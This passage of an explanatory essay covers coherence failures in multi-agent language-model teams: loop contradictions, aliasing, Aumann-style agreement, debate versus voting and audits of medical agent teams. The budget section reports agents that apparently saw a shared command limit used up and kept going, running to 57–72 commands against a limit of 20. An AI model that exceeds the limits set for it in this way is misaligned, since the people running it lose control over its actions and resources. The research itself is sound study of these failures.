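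Even with honest agents, the result depends on which events the test includes. The procedure would catch the misunderstanding about "stable" if the test included a substation that was out of danger but still fragile, because one agent would call it stable and the other would not. If every substation in the test was either fully working or completely out of service, the agents would agree each time, and the word "stable" would pass the test despite the misunderstanding.

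## How can agents whose views agree pair by pair still contradict one another?

A team's views are globally consistent when they could all be true at once. The three beliefs about file versions in the earlier example were not globally consistent, although any two of them were compatible.

### Three rules that can't all hold

Suppose agents A, B and C each run on one of two servers, east or west, under three rules:

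- A and B use the same server, because they share a file.
- B and C use the same server, because they share a database.
- A and C use different servers, because C is A's backup.

Any two of these rules can hold together. If all three agents are on the east server, only the backup rule fails. If C then moves west, only the database rule fails. But following both the file and database rules puts A and C on the same server, which the backup rule forbids, so none of the eight possible arrangements satisfies all three rules.

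A pairwise review can easily miss the contradiction. Suppose each pair keeps a record of the arrangements it would accept. A and B's record allows B to be on either server, and so does B and C's. The same is true of A and C, so any two records list the same options for the agent they share. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) uses a version of this puzzle and attributes the mistake to comparing what each agent considers *possible*. If the agents had already committed to particular servers, checking the rules against those choices would reveal the broken rule.

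Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, if ten agents form a ring with nine "same server" rules and one "different server" rule between neighbours, any nine of the rules can hold together, but all ten cannot. Heng proves that for any group size, some set of rules passes every check of that size and is still impossible as a whole.

### A metre that grows to 1.016 metres

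Contradictions of this kind also arise when agents translate between formats. In another of Heng's examples, three agents record the length of one beam. The design agent converts metres to millimetres, the fabrication agent converts millimetres to inches, and the cost agent converts inches back to metres. The fabrication agent divides by 25 when it should divide by 25.4:

1 m × 1000 = 1000 mm

1000 mm ÷ 25 = 40 in

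40 in × 0.0254 = 1.016 m

A factor of 25 looks plausible, and it would pass a test in which two agents converted a length to inches and back, because multiplying by 25 undoes dividing by 25. The error appears only after a length has gone through the full circuit of agents.

Conversions like these are consistent exactly when every loop returns the value it started with. A network can have a huge number of loops, but there is no need to check them all. One can choose just enough links to connect all the agents without forming a loop, pass a value along those links, and then compare the results across each remaining link. If the network is connected, this takes

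number of links − number of agents + 1

comparisons. The three beam agents need one, and ten agents that all exchange data with one another need 45 − 10 + 1 = 36. Heng planted 600 loop errors in artificial networks, and this method found all of them, while pairwise checks found none. That was certain in advance from the mathematics, so it gives no idea of how often such errors occur.

Some researchers describe these networks with *sheaves*. A sheaf specifies what each agent can record and how to extract the part it shares with each neighbour. A "global section" assigns every agent a record so that neighbours match on everything they share. *Asynchronous Nonlinear Sheaf Diffusion for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) uses it as the test of whether the agents' states are coherent. *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination via Sheaf-ADMM* (2026) describes a way to reach a global section, in which each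 agent repeatedly corrects its state according to how far it disagrees with its neighbours. Neighbours have to agree only on relevant summaries of what they record.

Agreement reached like this can still be useless. With the faulty conversion, a length x has to satisfy x = 1.016x, and the only solution is zero, so agents that kept making simple corrections would gradually shrink the beam to nothing. The choice of sheaf matters too, and *Topological Sheaves of Irreducibility* (2026) warns that researchers who fit a sheaf after seeing the results can choose one that produces the pattern they want. One of its remedies is to derive the sheaf beforehand from the system's interface specification.

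### Why pairwise checks work on a tree

Without the backup rule, the three agents on the servers form a chain, so pairwise agreement is enough to make all three views consistent. Whichever server A chooses, B has an option that fits it because A and B agree, and C has an option that fits B's because B and C agree. The same method works on any tree-shaped network, such as a manager with several assistants, because each new agent has to fit only one agent that has already chosen. In a loop, the last agent has to fit two neighbours at once, and although pairwise agreement guarantees an option that fits each neighbour separately, there may be no single option that fits both.

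Two records should count as agreeing only if they list the same options for whatever they share. Suppose A can work only if B is on the east server, and C only if B is on the west. Each pair can find an arrangement, but all three can't. These two records don't agree, because one lists only "east" for B and the other only "west".

Anything that two agents share must also be visible to every agent on the path between them, because otherwise they have a direct link that the tree leaves out. Pairwise checks through a manager are therefore sufficient only if the manager holds all the information the agents share, and a manager that receives summaries may not hold all of it. Catriel Beeri, Ronald Fagin and other database researchers proved the general result in the early 1980s.

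### When different worlds look the same

The servers and the beam are examples of what Heng calls a gluing failure, in which the agents' views match wherever they overlap but no possible world fits all of them. *Global Coherence* also describes a second failure, *aliasing*, in which different worlds look the same to all the agents but call for different actions. A team can have either failure without the other.

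Suppose a team has to send a client the version of a file that the client approved, but nothing the agents can see indicates whether that was version 2 or version 3. Let x be a possible world, Ω(x) everything the team observes in it, and C(x) the set of valid actions. Heng's aliasing theorem gives the exact condition under which a team that acts on its observations can always act validly. For every observation y,

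⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all worlds x with Ω(x) = y

In words, worlds that look the same must have at least one valid action in common. The proof is short:

- If a team always acts validly, it takes the same action in all the worlds that look the same, and that action is valid in each of them. So they have a valid action in common.
- If worlds that look the same always have a valid action in common, the team can simply choose it.

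Discussion can't resolve this, because the agents compute every message from what they have already observed, so the conversation would go the same way in each of the worlds. Discussion does help if one agent has seen something the others haven't, since Ω(x) covers the whole team's observations.

Guessing helps to a limited extent. Suppose k worlds look the same and no action is valid in more than one of them. Let pᵢ be the probability that the team acts validly in world i. The team chooses each action with the same probability in every world, and each action counts as a success in at most one, so

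p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≤ 1

At least one of these probabilities must therefore be 1/k or less. The team can reach 1/k in every world by listing one valid action for each world and choosing from the list with equal probability.

This limit concerns the worst case. If clients approve the latest version 90% of the time, a team that always sends the latest version will be right 90% of the time, not 50%. The theorem also doesn't apply if some cautious action is valid in every world. For example, the team doesn't have to guess if it is allowed to ask the client first.

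*Global Coherence* is a preprint by one author, Heng, who works at the company Tote AI. The results on trees and loops are established mathematics. The aliasing theorem's formulation in terms of valid actions is new, but researchers in reinforcement learning and distributed computing have long used versions of the idea behind it. The proofs are easy to check, so the single author matters more for the experiments, which are small and mostly use one model.

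### Hiding one event

In one experiment, Heng gave GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, 40 tasks. In each, the model read a log of 60 events in which three teams made, reversed and restored changes to a shared setting, then had to name the current version. The last event was one of three operations, each leading to a different version, and was either visible or blanked out.

| What the model could use | Event visible | Event hidden |
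|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that could read any event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| A sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Guessing would give about 13 correct answers, and none of the low scores is significantly above that. This was almost inevitable because the prompt was the same whichever version was correct, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. The model's stated confidence is more informative. It fell from 100% to between 35% and 45% when the event was hidden, so it apparently reflected the fact that the model was mostly guessing.

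In a companion study by Heng, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both did worse than chance when the event was hidden. Guessing would get about 27 of the 80 tasks right, but Haiku got at most 6 and Opus got between 13 and 21. In 76 of the tasks, Haiku answered as if the hidden event had changed nothing, which was never true. So the way a model handles missing information can make its results worse than the theorem requires.

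### A budget that no one enforces

Agents can exceed a shared budget even when each agent's plan is within it. Suppose two agents share a budget of ten tool calls and have used none. If each plans to make six, together they will make twelve.

Heng tested this on TeamBench, a benchmark that gives agents separate roles and permissions. A planner, an executor and a verifier, all running on GPT-6 Sol, had 20 commands between them for a task. Each arrangement had five runs:

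| Arrangement | Runs over budget |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that could see the live count | 4 of 5 |
| System refused every command after the 20th | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

The ordinary teams used between 57 and 72 commands. Showing the count reduced the median from 70 to 29, and enforcing the limit didn't lower the teams' average progress on the task. Enforcement made no difference in an earlier set of runs because the system was counting something other than the commands that teams were overusing.

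Heng concludes that a shared limit needs an owner, and that telling every agent the total is not enough. The experiment supports this for GPT-6 Sol, but a model that followed limits more strictly might do much better with the same display. Two agents acting at the same moment would probably overshoot by only a command or two, so a median of 29 suggests that the agents could see they had used up the budget and carried on.

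### Links that join two concepts by mistake

Before language models, researchers found loop contradictions in *ontologies*, formal vocabularies that define the concepts in a subject and how they relate. An alignment between two ontologies lists which of their concepts mean the same thing. *Chinese Whispers and Connected Alignments* (Kutz, Normann and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that matched "endurant" (roughly, a thing that persists through time) in one ontology with "physical-endurant" in another and with "non-physical-endurant" in a third. Each alignment was consistent on its own, but combining all three ontologies made the concept both physical and non-physical, so nothing could belong to it. Like the server puzzle, this loop has two "same" links and one "different" link.

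*The category of networks of ontologies* (2014) gives a more abstract example, a network that is inconsistent although none of its ontologies or alignments is. To find out how common such conflicts are, Heng examined public results from a yearly evaluation of ontology-matching programs. Each network covered seven ontologies about academic conferences. A network had a hidden collision if a chain of "same as" links led out of an ontology and back to a different concept in it, although each alignment looked fine on its own. Of the 45 networks from 2018 to 2024, 23 had hidden collisions.

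Some of these collisions are not errors, because the test counts any two names in one ontology as different in meaning. In 2025, five programs produced chains that equated "Author" with "Author_of_paper", two names in the same ontology that mean nearly the same thing. Collisions are still a useful but imperfect warning sign, since 41.7% of the links in the 2025 collisions were missing from the experts' reference alignment, compared with 27.0% of other links.

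Heng then gave 40 conflicts from these networks to GPT-6 Sol. When one agent saw all the proposed links, no conflicts remained. When separate agents each saw only one pair of ontologies, merging their work left hidden collisions in 9 of the 40 tasks. A pairwise check found none of the nine, and a check of the whole network found them all.

Fixing the nine conflicts was less successful. The system notified every agent on a faulty chain, and each one dropped its own link. They removed 47 links when nine would have been enough, and the overall accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

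Finding the smallest set of changes that makes a network consistent is computationally hard in general, and the smallest set may not be the correct one. Logic alone can't determine whether "endurant" should keep its match with the physical or the non-physical concept. *Repairing Networks of EL⊥ Ontologies using Weakening and Completing* (2024) therefore assumes access to an expert who can judge whether any given statement is true.

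### Could a stronger model fix these failures?

Heng argues that a stronger model can't solve the problem, because it still can't see what is missing from its context. For aliasing, this follows from the theorem as long as the agents can't observe anything new and have no action that is valid in every world. But real agents can often open another log or ask someone. Heng also proves that questions solve the problem exactly when the answers separate the worlds into groups that each share a valid action. Choosing those questions takes skill, so a stronger model may succeed with tools that a weaker one uses badly. It may also notice a clue that the weaker model overlooked, which the theorem doesn't rule out because it covers only information absent from the agents' combined observations.

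Gluing failures are different because the agents may already have all the necessary information between them. GPT-6 Sol left no conflicts when one agent could see the whole network, so ability does matter once the information is in one place.

Independent evidence comes from Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, who studied forecasts that several language models make in parts. In one case, four models each estimated the probability that a particular sector would produce the largest American AI start-up flotation of 2026. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no model knew that, and their estimates added up to 250%. Kotawala measures incoherence as the distance to the nearest set of probabilities that could all be correct. For m options of which exactly one will happen, this is usually

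distance = |p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − 1| / √m

which gives 1.5 / √4 = 0.75 in this case.

Estimates for such questions were incoherent 94% of the time with a panel of smaller models and 97.8% of the time with a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the latter run without its reasoning step. These percentages include tiny discrepancies. The stronger panel was closer to coherence on average, at a distance of 0.072 compared with 0.118 for the smaller models, and only 43% of its results were more than 0.05 away.

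Giving the models more information about the whole question also helped. On 20 questions, Kotawala showed each model the full list of options, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 100%, and the other models' estimates. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298. A reasoning model that could query the others repeatedly before submitting an answer showed no incoherence in any of 200 results, but it needed nearly seven calls per option.

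A short program can achieve the same coherence with one call per option, usually by subtracting an equal amount from each estimate. In the flotation example, it would subtract 37.5 percentage points from all four. But someone has to specify that exactly one of the options will happen, and Kotawala warns that the corrected probabilities can still be badly wrong.

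## Does discussion bring diverging agents back into agreement?

Under certain assumptions, ideal reasoners who discuss their different views must end up agreeing. Language models that debate often reach agreement too, but there is little experimental evidence that debating makes them more accurate.

### Why ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who share a prior but receive different private information. He proved that if their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

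To see why, suppose each agent's information sorts the possible states of the world into groups that it can't tell apart. If π is the shared prior and P is the group that contains the true state, agent A's probability for an event E is

π(E ∩ P) / π(P)

Suppose it is common knowledge that A's probability for E is *a* and B's is *b*. Let M be the set of states that this common knowledge leaves open. M is a union of A's groups, and A's probability for E is *a* in each of them, so the probability of E within M is *a*. M is also a union of B's groups, so by the same reasoning this probability is *b*. Therefore *a* = *b*.

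The theorem requires a common prior and common knowledge of the two opinions. It also assumes that the agents use the same list of possible states and agree on which of them count as E. Mutual knowledge of the opinions isn't enough. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives an example of two people with a common prior who know that they disagree, which is possible because their disagreement isn't common knowledge.

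Conversation can resolve that disagreement. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) restate a result they first proved in 1982. If the number of states is finite and two such agents take turns stating their probabilities, each updating on what the other says, they always agree after a finite number of turns.

### A dialogue about nine versions

Suppose a client approved one of nine versions of a file, and agents A and B consider each equally likely. Both know that versions 3 and 4 contain an error, and they want to find the probability that the approved version contains an error.

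A can see whether the approved version dates from Monday (versions 1–3), Tuesday (4–6) or Wednesday (7–9). B can see whether Xu (1–4), Yates (5–8) or Zane (9) wrote it. The client approved version 1, so A sees "Monday" and B sees "Xu".

| Turn | Statement | What the other agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: "33%" | The day wasn't Wednesday, or A would have said 0%. |
| 2 | B: "50%" | The writer was Xu, or B would have said 0%. |
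| 3 | A: "33%" | The day wasn't Tuesday, or A would now know it was version 4 and say 100%. |
| 4 | B: "33%" | Nothing new. The agents agree. |

B never learns any of A's evidence directly. It gives up its 50% estimate because A heard that estimate and didn't change its own.

### The same word for different events

The dialogue goes wrong if the agents use "error" differently. Suppose version 2 contains a spelling mistake, which B counts as an error and A doesn't, and each assumes that the other uses the word as it does. A again says "33%". B would have expected A to say 67% on a Monday, because versions 2 and 3 both contain errors by B's definition. Since 33% fits only a Tuesday, B concludes that it was one. B also knows that Xu wrote the file, so it concludes that the file is version 4 and replies "100%".

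B is now certain of something false, although it drew the correct conclusion from its own definition. The agents still have the same prior over the nine versions, but they no longer agree on which versions make up the event.

By A's definition, B could have said 50% or 0% at that point, but never 100%. A will therefore find that something is wrong if it checks B's reply against what B could have said. If A simply trusts B, the two will agree on 100%. Trust would normally be reasonable because, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis point out, when one rational agent is absolutely certain, the other must agree immediately.

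In principle, the agents could treat the meaning of "error" as another unknown fact about the world. *The Complexity of Agreement* notes that agents with a truly common prior would also assign the same probabilities to each reading of an ambiguous sentence. B would then have considered the narrower definition from the start, and A's surprising numbers would count as evidence for it. This is demanding for real agents, because they would need to have thought of the other meaning already. The same problem arises when an agent overlooks some other possibility, as in the earlier example where one agent never considered that its partner might have crashed.

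### Agreement without the truth

Even a perfect dialogue guarantees only that the agents agree. If the client had approved version 3, A and B would have had the same conversation and settled on 33%, although the file would certainly have contained an error. If their shared prior is badly wrong, they will usually agree on a badly wrong answer. Two copies of one language model probably have more similar priors than most pairs of agents, so they should agree more easily, but their answers should be no more accurate.

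The agents can also agree before they have used everything they know. Suppose a file opens correctly only if its format matches the client's software. Each can be old or new, and all four combinations are equally likely. A knows the format and B knows the software. Each announces a 50% chance that the file will open correctly, so they agree at once and neither learns anything, although together they have enough information to be certain. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) also describes two agents whose beliefs don't change when they announce them. Agents in this position need to exchange their evidence, because they learn nothing new from exchanging conclusions.

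A transcript of opinions can't show whether the agents reasoned well. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the start of a rational dialogue, as long as nobody contradicts a claim of absolute certainty. In one of their examples, the agents say 1/4 four times and then both move to 3/4. An observer who stopped the conversation after two turns would have wrongly concluded that the agents had settled on 1/4.

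### Debate compared with a vote

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. A majority vote after the last round typically decides the final answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tried to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the vote. They gave five copies of a small model questions from seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. They compared a vote on the copies' first answers with three forms of debate. In the first, each copy saw all the others' answers; in the second, it saw only some of them; and in the third, a central agent merged the answers.

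| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Same form of debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| Vote on first answers, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote also used only five answers per question, while two rounds of debate used fifteen, because every agent answered once at the start and once in each round. Giving the vote fifteen answers too would make the comparison equal and would probably increase its lead.

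However, that lead depends heavily on the arithmetic benchmark, where Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 76% after two rounds of its best form of debate. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Llama's vote still led by about two points without arithmetic. For both models, the forms of debate with a central agent did worse on average than a single agent.

Both models are small and old. Choi and colleagues repeated two of the benchmarks with the larger Qwen2.5 32B, and the vote again matched the best debate. On school mathematics, the vote scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%. On everyday situations, both scored 86.7%.

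They explain the results with a simple model of debate. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five agents starts with three tokens for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Each agent answers by drawing one of its tokens at random, so it is right 60% of the time. After each round, it adds one token for every answer given, including its own. On average, three of the five new tokens are right, which gives the agent six right tokens out of ten, or 60% again. A lucky round raises its chance of being right and an unlucky one lowers it, but the expected chance stays at 60%, which makes the process a martingale.

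A vote on the first answers does better because it combines independent attempts. If each of five agents is right with probability 60%, the majority is right 68% of the time, and with fifteen agents, 79%. But a vote also makes the model's favoured answer more likely to win when that answer is wrong. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a question, the majority of five agents is right 32% of the time, and the majority of fifteen, 21%.

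The agents in this theory only count answers and never consider the reasons for them, so the theory excludes the possibility that an agent with a good argument will persuade the others. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a 2025 theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat a majority vote under other conditions. Which theory applies depends on how real models behave. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round. The agents apparently lost about as many right answers as they gained, so any good arguments they made had little overall effect.

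### Six medical teams

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied six systems in which language models play a team of doctors. The agents analyse a case, usually comment on one another's views, and produce a joint answer. The researchers tested each system with each of four models on 100 questions from each of six medical question sets, three of which included images.

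These are the results on the MedQA benchmark, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and on the much harder MedXpertQA:

| Model | MedQA, alone | MedQA, six teams | MedXpertQA, alone | MedXpertQA, six teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 91–94% | 66% | 69–73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 92–95% | 46% | 46–50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93% | 90–92% | 33% | 30–41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 74–85% | 17% | 13–19% |

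The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of team. On MedXpertQA, Gemini alone beat every team built from another model. Gemini teams all did better still, but on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers, all six GPT-5.2 teams did worse than GPT-5.2 alone. Averaged over all models and question sets, a single model scored 73.7%, and the six teams scored between 70.2% and 74.3%. The teams did no better on average, even though they used more computation than the single model, which gave one short answer to each question.

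To find out what went wrong, Zhu and colleagues had another language model check the teams' work for ten kinds of failure. In 98.4% of cases, agents repeated earlier views without adding or correcting anything. A single repetition was enough to count a case, and repeating a correct diagnosis does no harm, so the figure overstates the problem. Still, it suggests that agents rarely gave an independent assessment in the later rounds.

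In 28.8% of cases, a team gave weight to an agent's role instead of checking its claim. In one case, two specialist agents looking at a pelvic scan chose answer A, but the agent that wrote the summary chose B because the "radiologist" had. A human radiologist's opinion deserves extra weight because of their training, but the same model played every role, so the title was no evidence of greater expertise.

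The teams overruled a correct minority in 5.1% of all cases. The rate was under 4% when teams combined their views in the first round and between 17% and 19% when they did so in the second or third. Many cases had no correct minority, so the teams must have overruled more than 5.1% of the correct minorities that did exist. In one example, the radiologist correctly saw enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the team kept the view of the two agents that considered them normal.

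Conflicting claims also became more common as discussions continued. In the system MedAgents, the share of checks that found an unresolved conflict rose from 4.7% in the first round's review to 82.2% in the third round's analysis. These increases show that agents that disagree at first often continue without resolving their disagreement. They don't prove that longer discussion makes agents worse, because MedAgents and two of the other systems stop as soon as they reach a consensus, which leaves only disputed cases for the third round.

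Agents sometimes agreed on an answer but not on the reasoning behind it. For example, three specialist agents chose the same answer about a cancer using incompatible rules for staging it, and the agent that combined their views mistook this real disagreement for a difference in terminology. This is the reverse of the misunderstanding about "error".

The exact rates are uncertain. Medical experts reviewed 200 of the failures that the automatic checker reported, 20 of each kind, and rejected 48, or about a quarter. The checker ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the models under test.

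### Do different models help?

Reid and colleagues list two risks that could explain such results: "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, and conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors. The medical study fits both descriptions, but it can't show how much a shared model contributed, because every team used a single model throughout. Zhu and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of how the teams were organised, but it may have disadvantaged ReConcile, a system built to find a consensus among *diverse* models.

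Diversity can supply missing knowledge if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each get 70% of questions right. A majority vote also gets 70% right if they always make the same mistakes, but 78% if their mistakes are independent. Real models presumably fall somewhere in between. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) makes a similar point about the theory of debate by Choi and colleagues. In that theory, diversity improves a group's chances at the start but doesn't make discussion any more likely to find the right answer.

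An easier way to make agents differ is to give copies of one model different roles. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen2.5 7B to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, and gave them medical questions. The best debates reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a vote. On school mathematics, with a different set of roles, voting scored higher, at 93.7% to 89.0%. A role can change which parts of its knowledge a model uses, but it can't add facts the model never learned. In 42.7% of cases, the medical agents answered without even using the specialist reasoning their role called for.

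Using different models adds real diversity, but the models may understand each other less well. In the study of failed discussions described earlier, Pitre and colleagues found that teams of one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more often failed to recover from a mistake. This suggests that diversity brings both new knowledge and more misunderstanding, though comparing the kinds of failure doesn't show which teams are right more often.

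### Changing the conversation

If ordinary debate doesn't tend towards the truth, designers can try to change it so that it does. Choi and colleagues tested two rules. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and in the other, an agent adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. In two-round debates where agents saw all the other answers, both rules raised Qwen2.5 7B's average from 73.3% to just over 76%. That is still slightly below the 76.9% it achieved with a vote and no debate, so the rules may mostly have limited the harm done by the discussion.

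Choi and colleagues also tested a rule, unusable in practice, that stopped agents from changing a correct answer. Accuracy rose to about 83%. This is an upper limit on what protecting correct answers could achieve, and probably a generous one, because an agent that guessed differently in each round would eventually guess correctly and keep that answer.

A more practical option is to give confident agents more influence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves that this makes the theoretical debate drift towards the right answer, provided that agents are more confident when they are right. Among the medical systems, ReConcile weights its final vote by confidence, but it averaged 73.6%, about the same as a single model. ReConcile also differs from a single model in many other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

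Restating the other agent's view before replying can expose a difference in meaning, as the paraphrase "I'll delete v2" did in the earlier example. In the case of the nine versions, B could have asked, "So the approved version dates from Tuesday?", and A would have corrected B.

Two of the medical systems, MedAgents and ColaCare, have a similar step in which one agent summarises everyone's views and the others say whether they agree. The systems averaged 73.3% and 74.3%, compared with 73.7% for a single model, so the step had no obvious benefit. But combining several opinions into one summary makes it easier to lose a disagreement, as with the incompatible staging rules. It would be better for each agent to restate one colleague's view and have that colleague check it.

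Asking for clarification has been tested even less in these systems. HealthcareAgent begins by checking whether a question needs clarification, and it had the lowest average of the six, at 70.2%. This is weak evidence about the value of asking, because exam questions are meant to be complete and HealthcareAgent, unlike the others, also has agents that review safety and ethics. A fair test would give agents ambiguous tasks and someone who can answer their questions, then compare the same team with and without the option to ask.

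The largest measured improvement so far has come from giving agents new information to discuss. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several sources, Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't reduce failures significantly.
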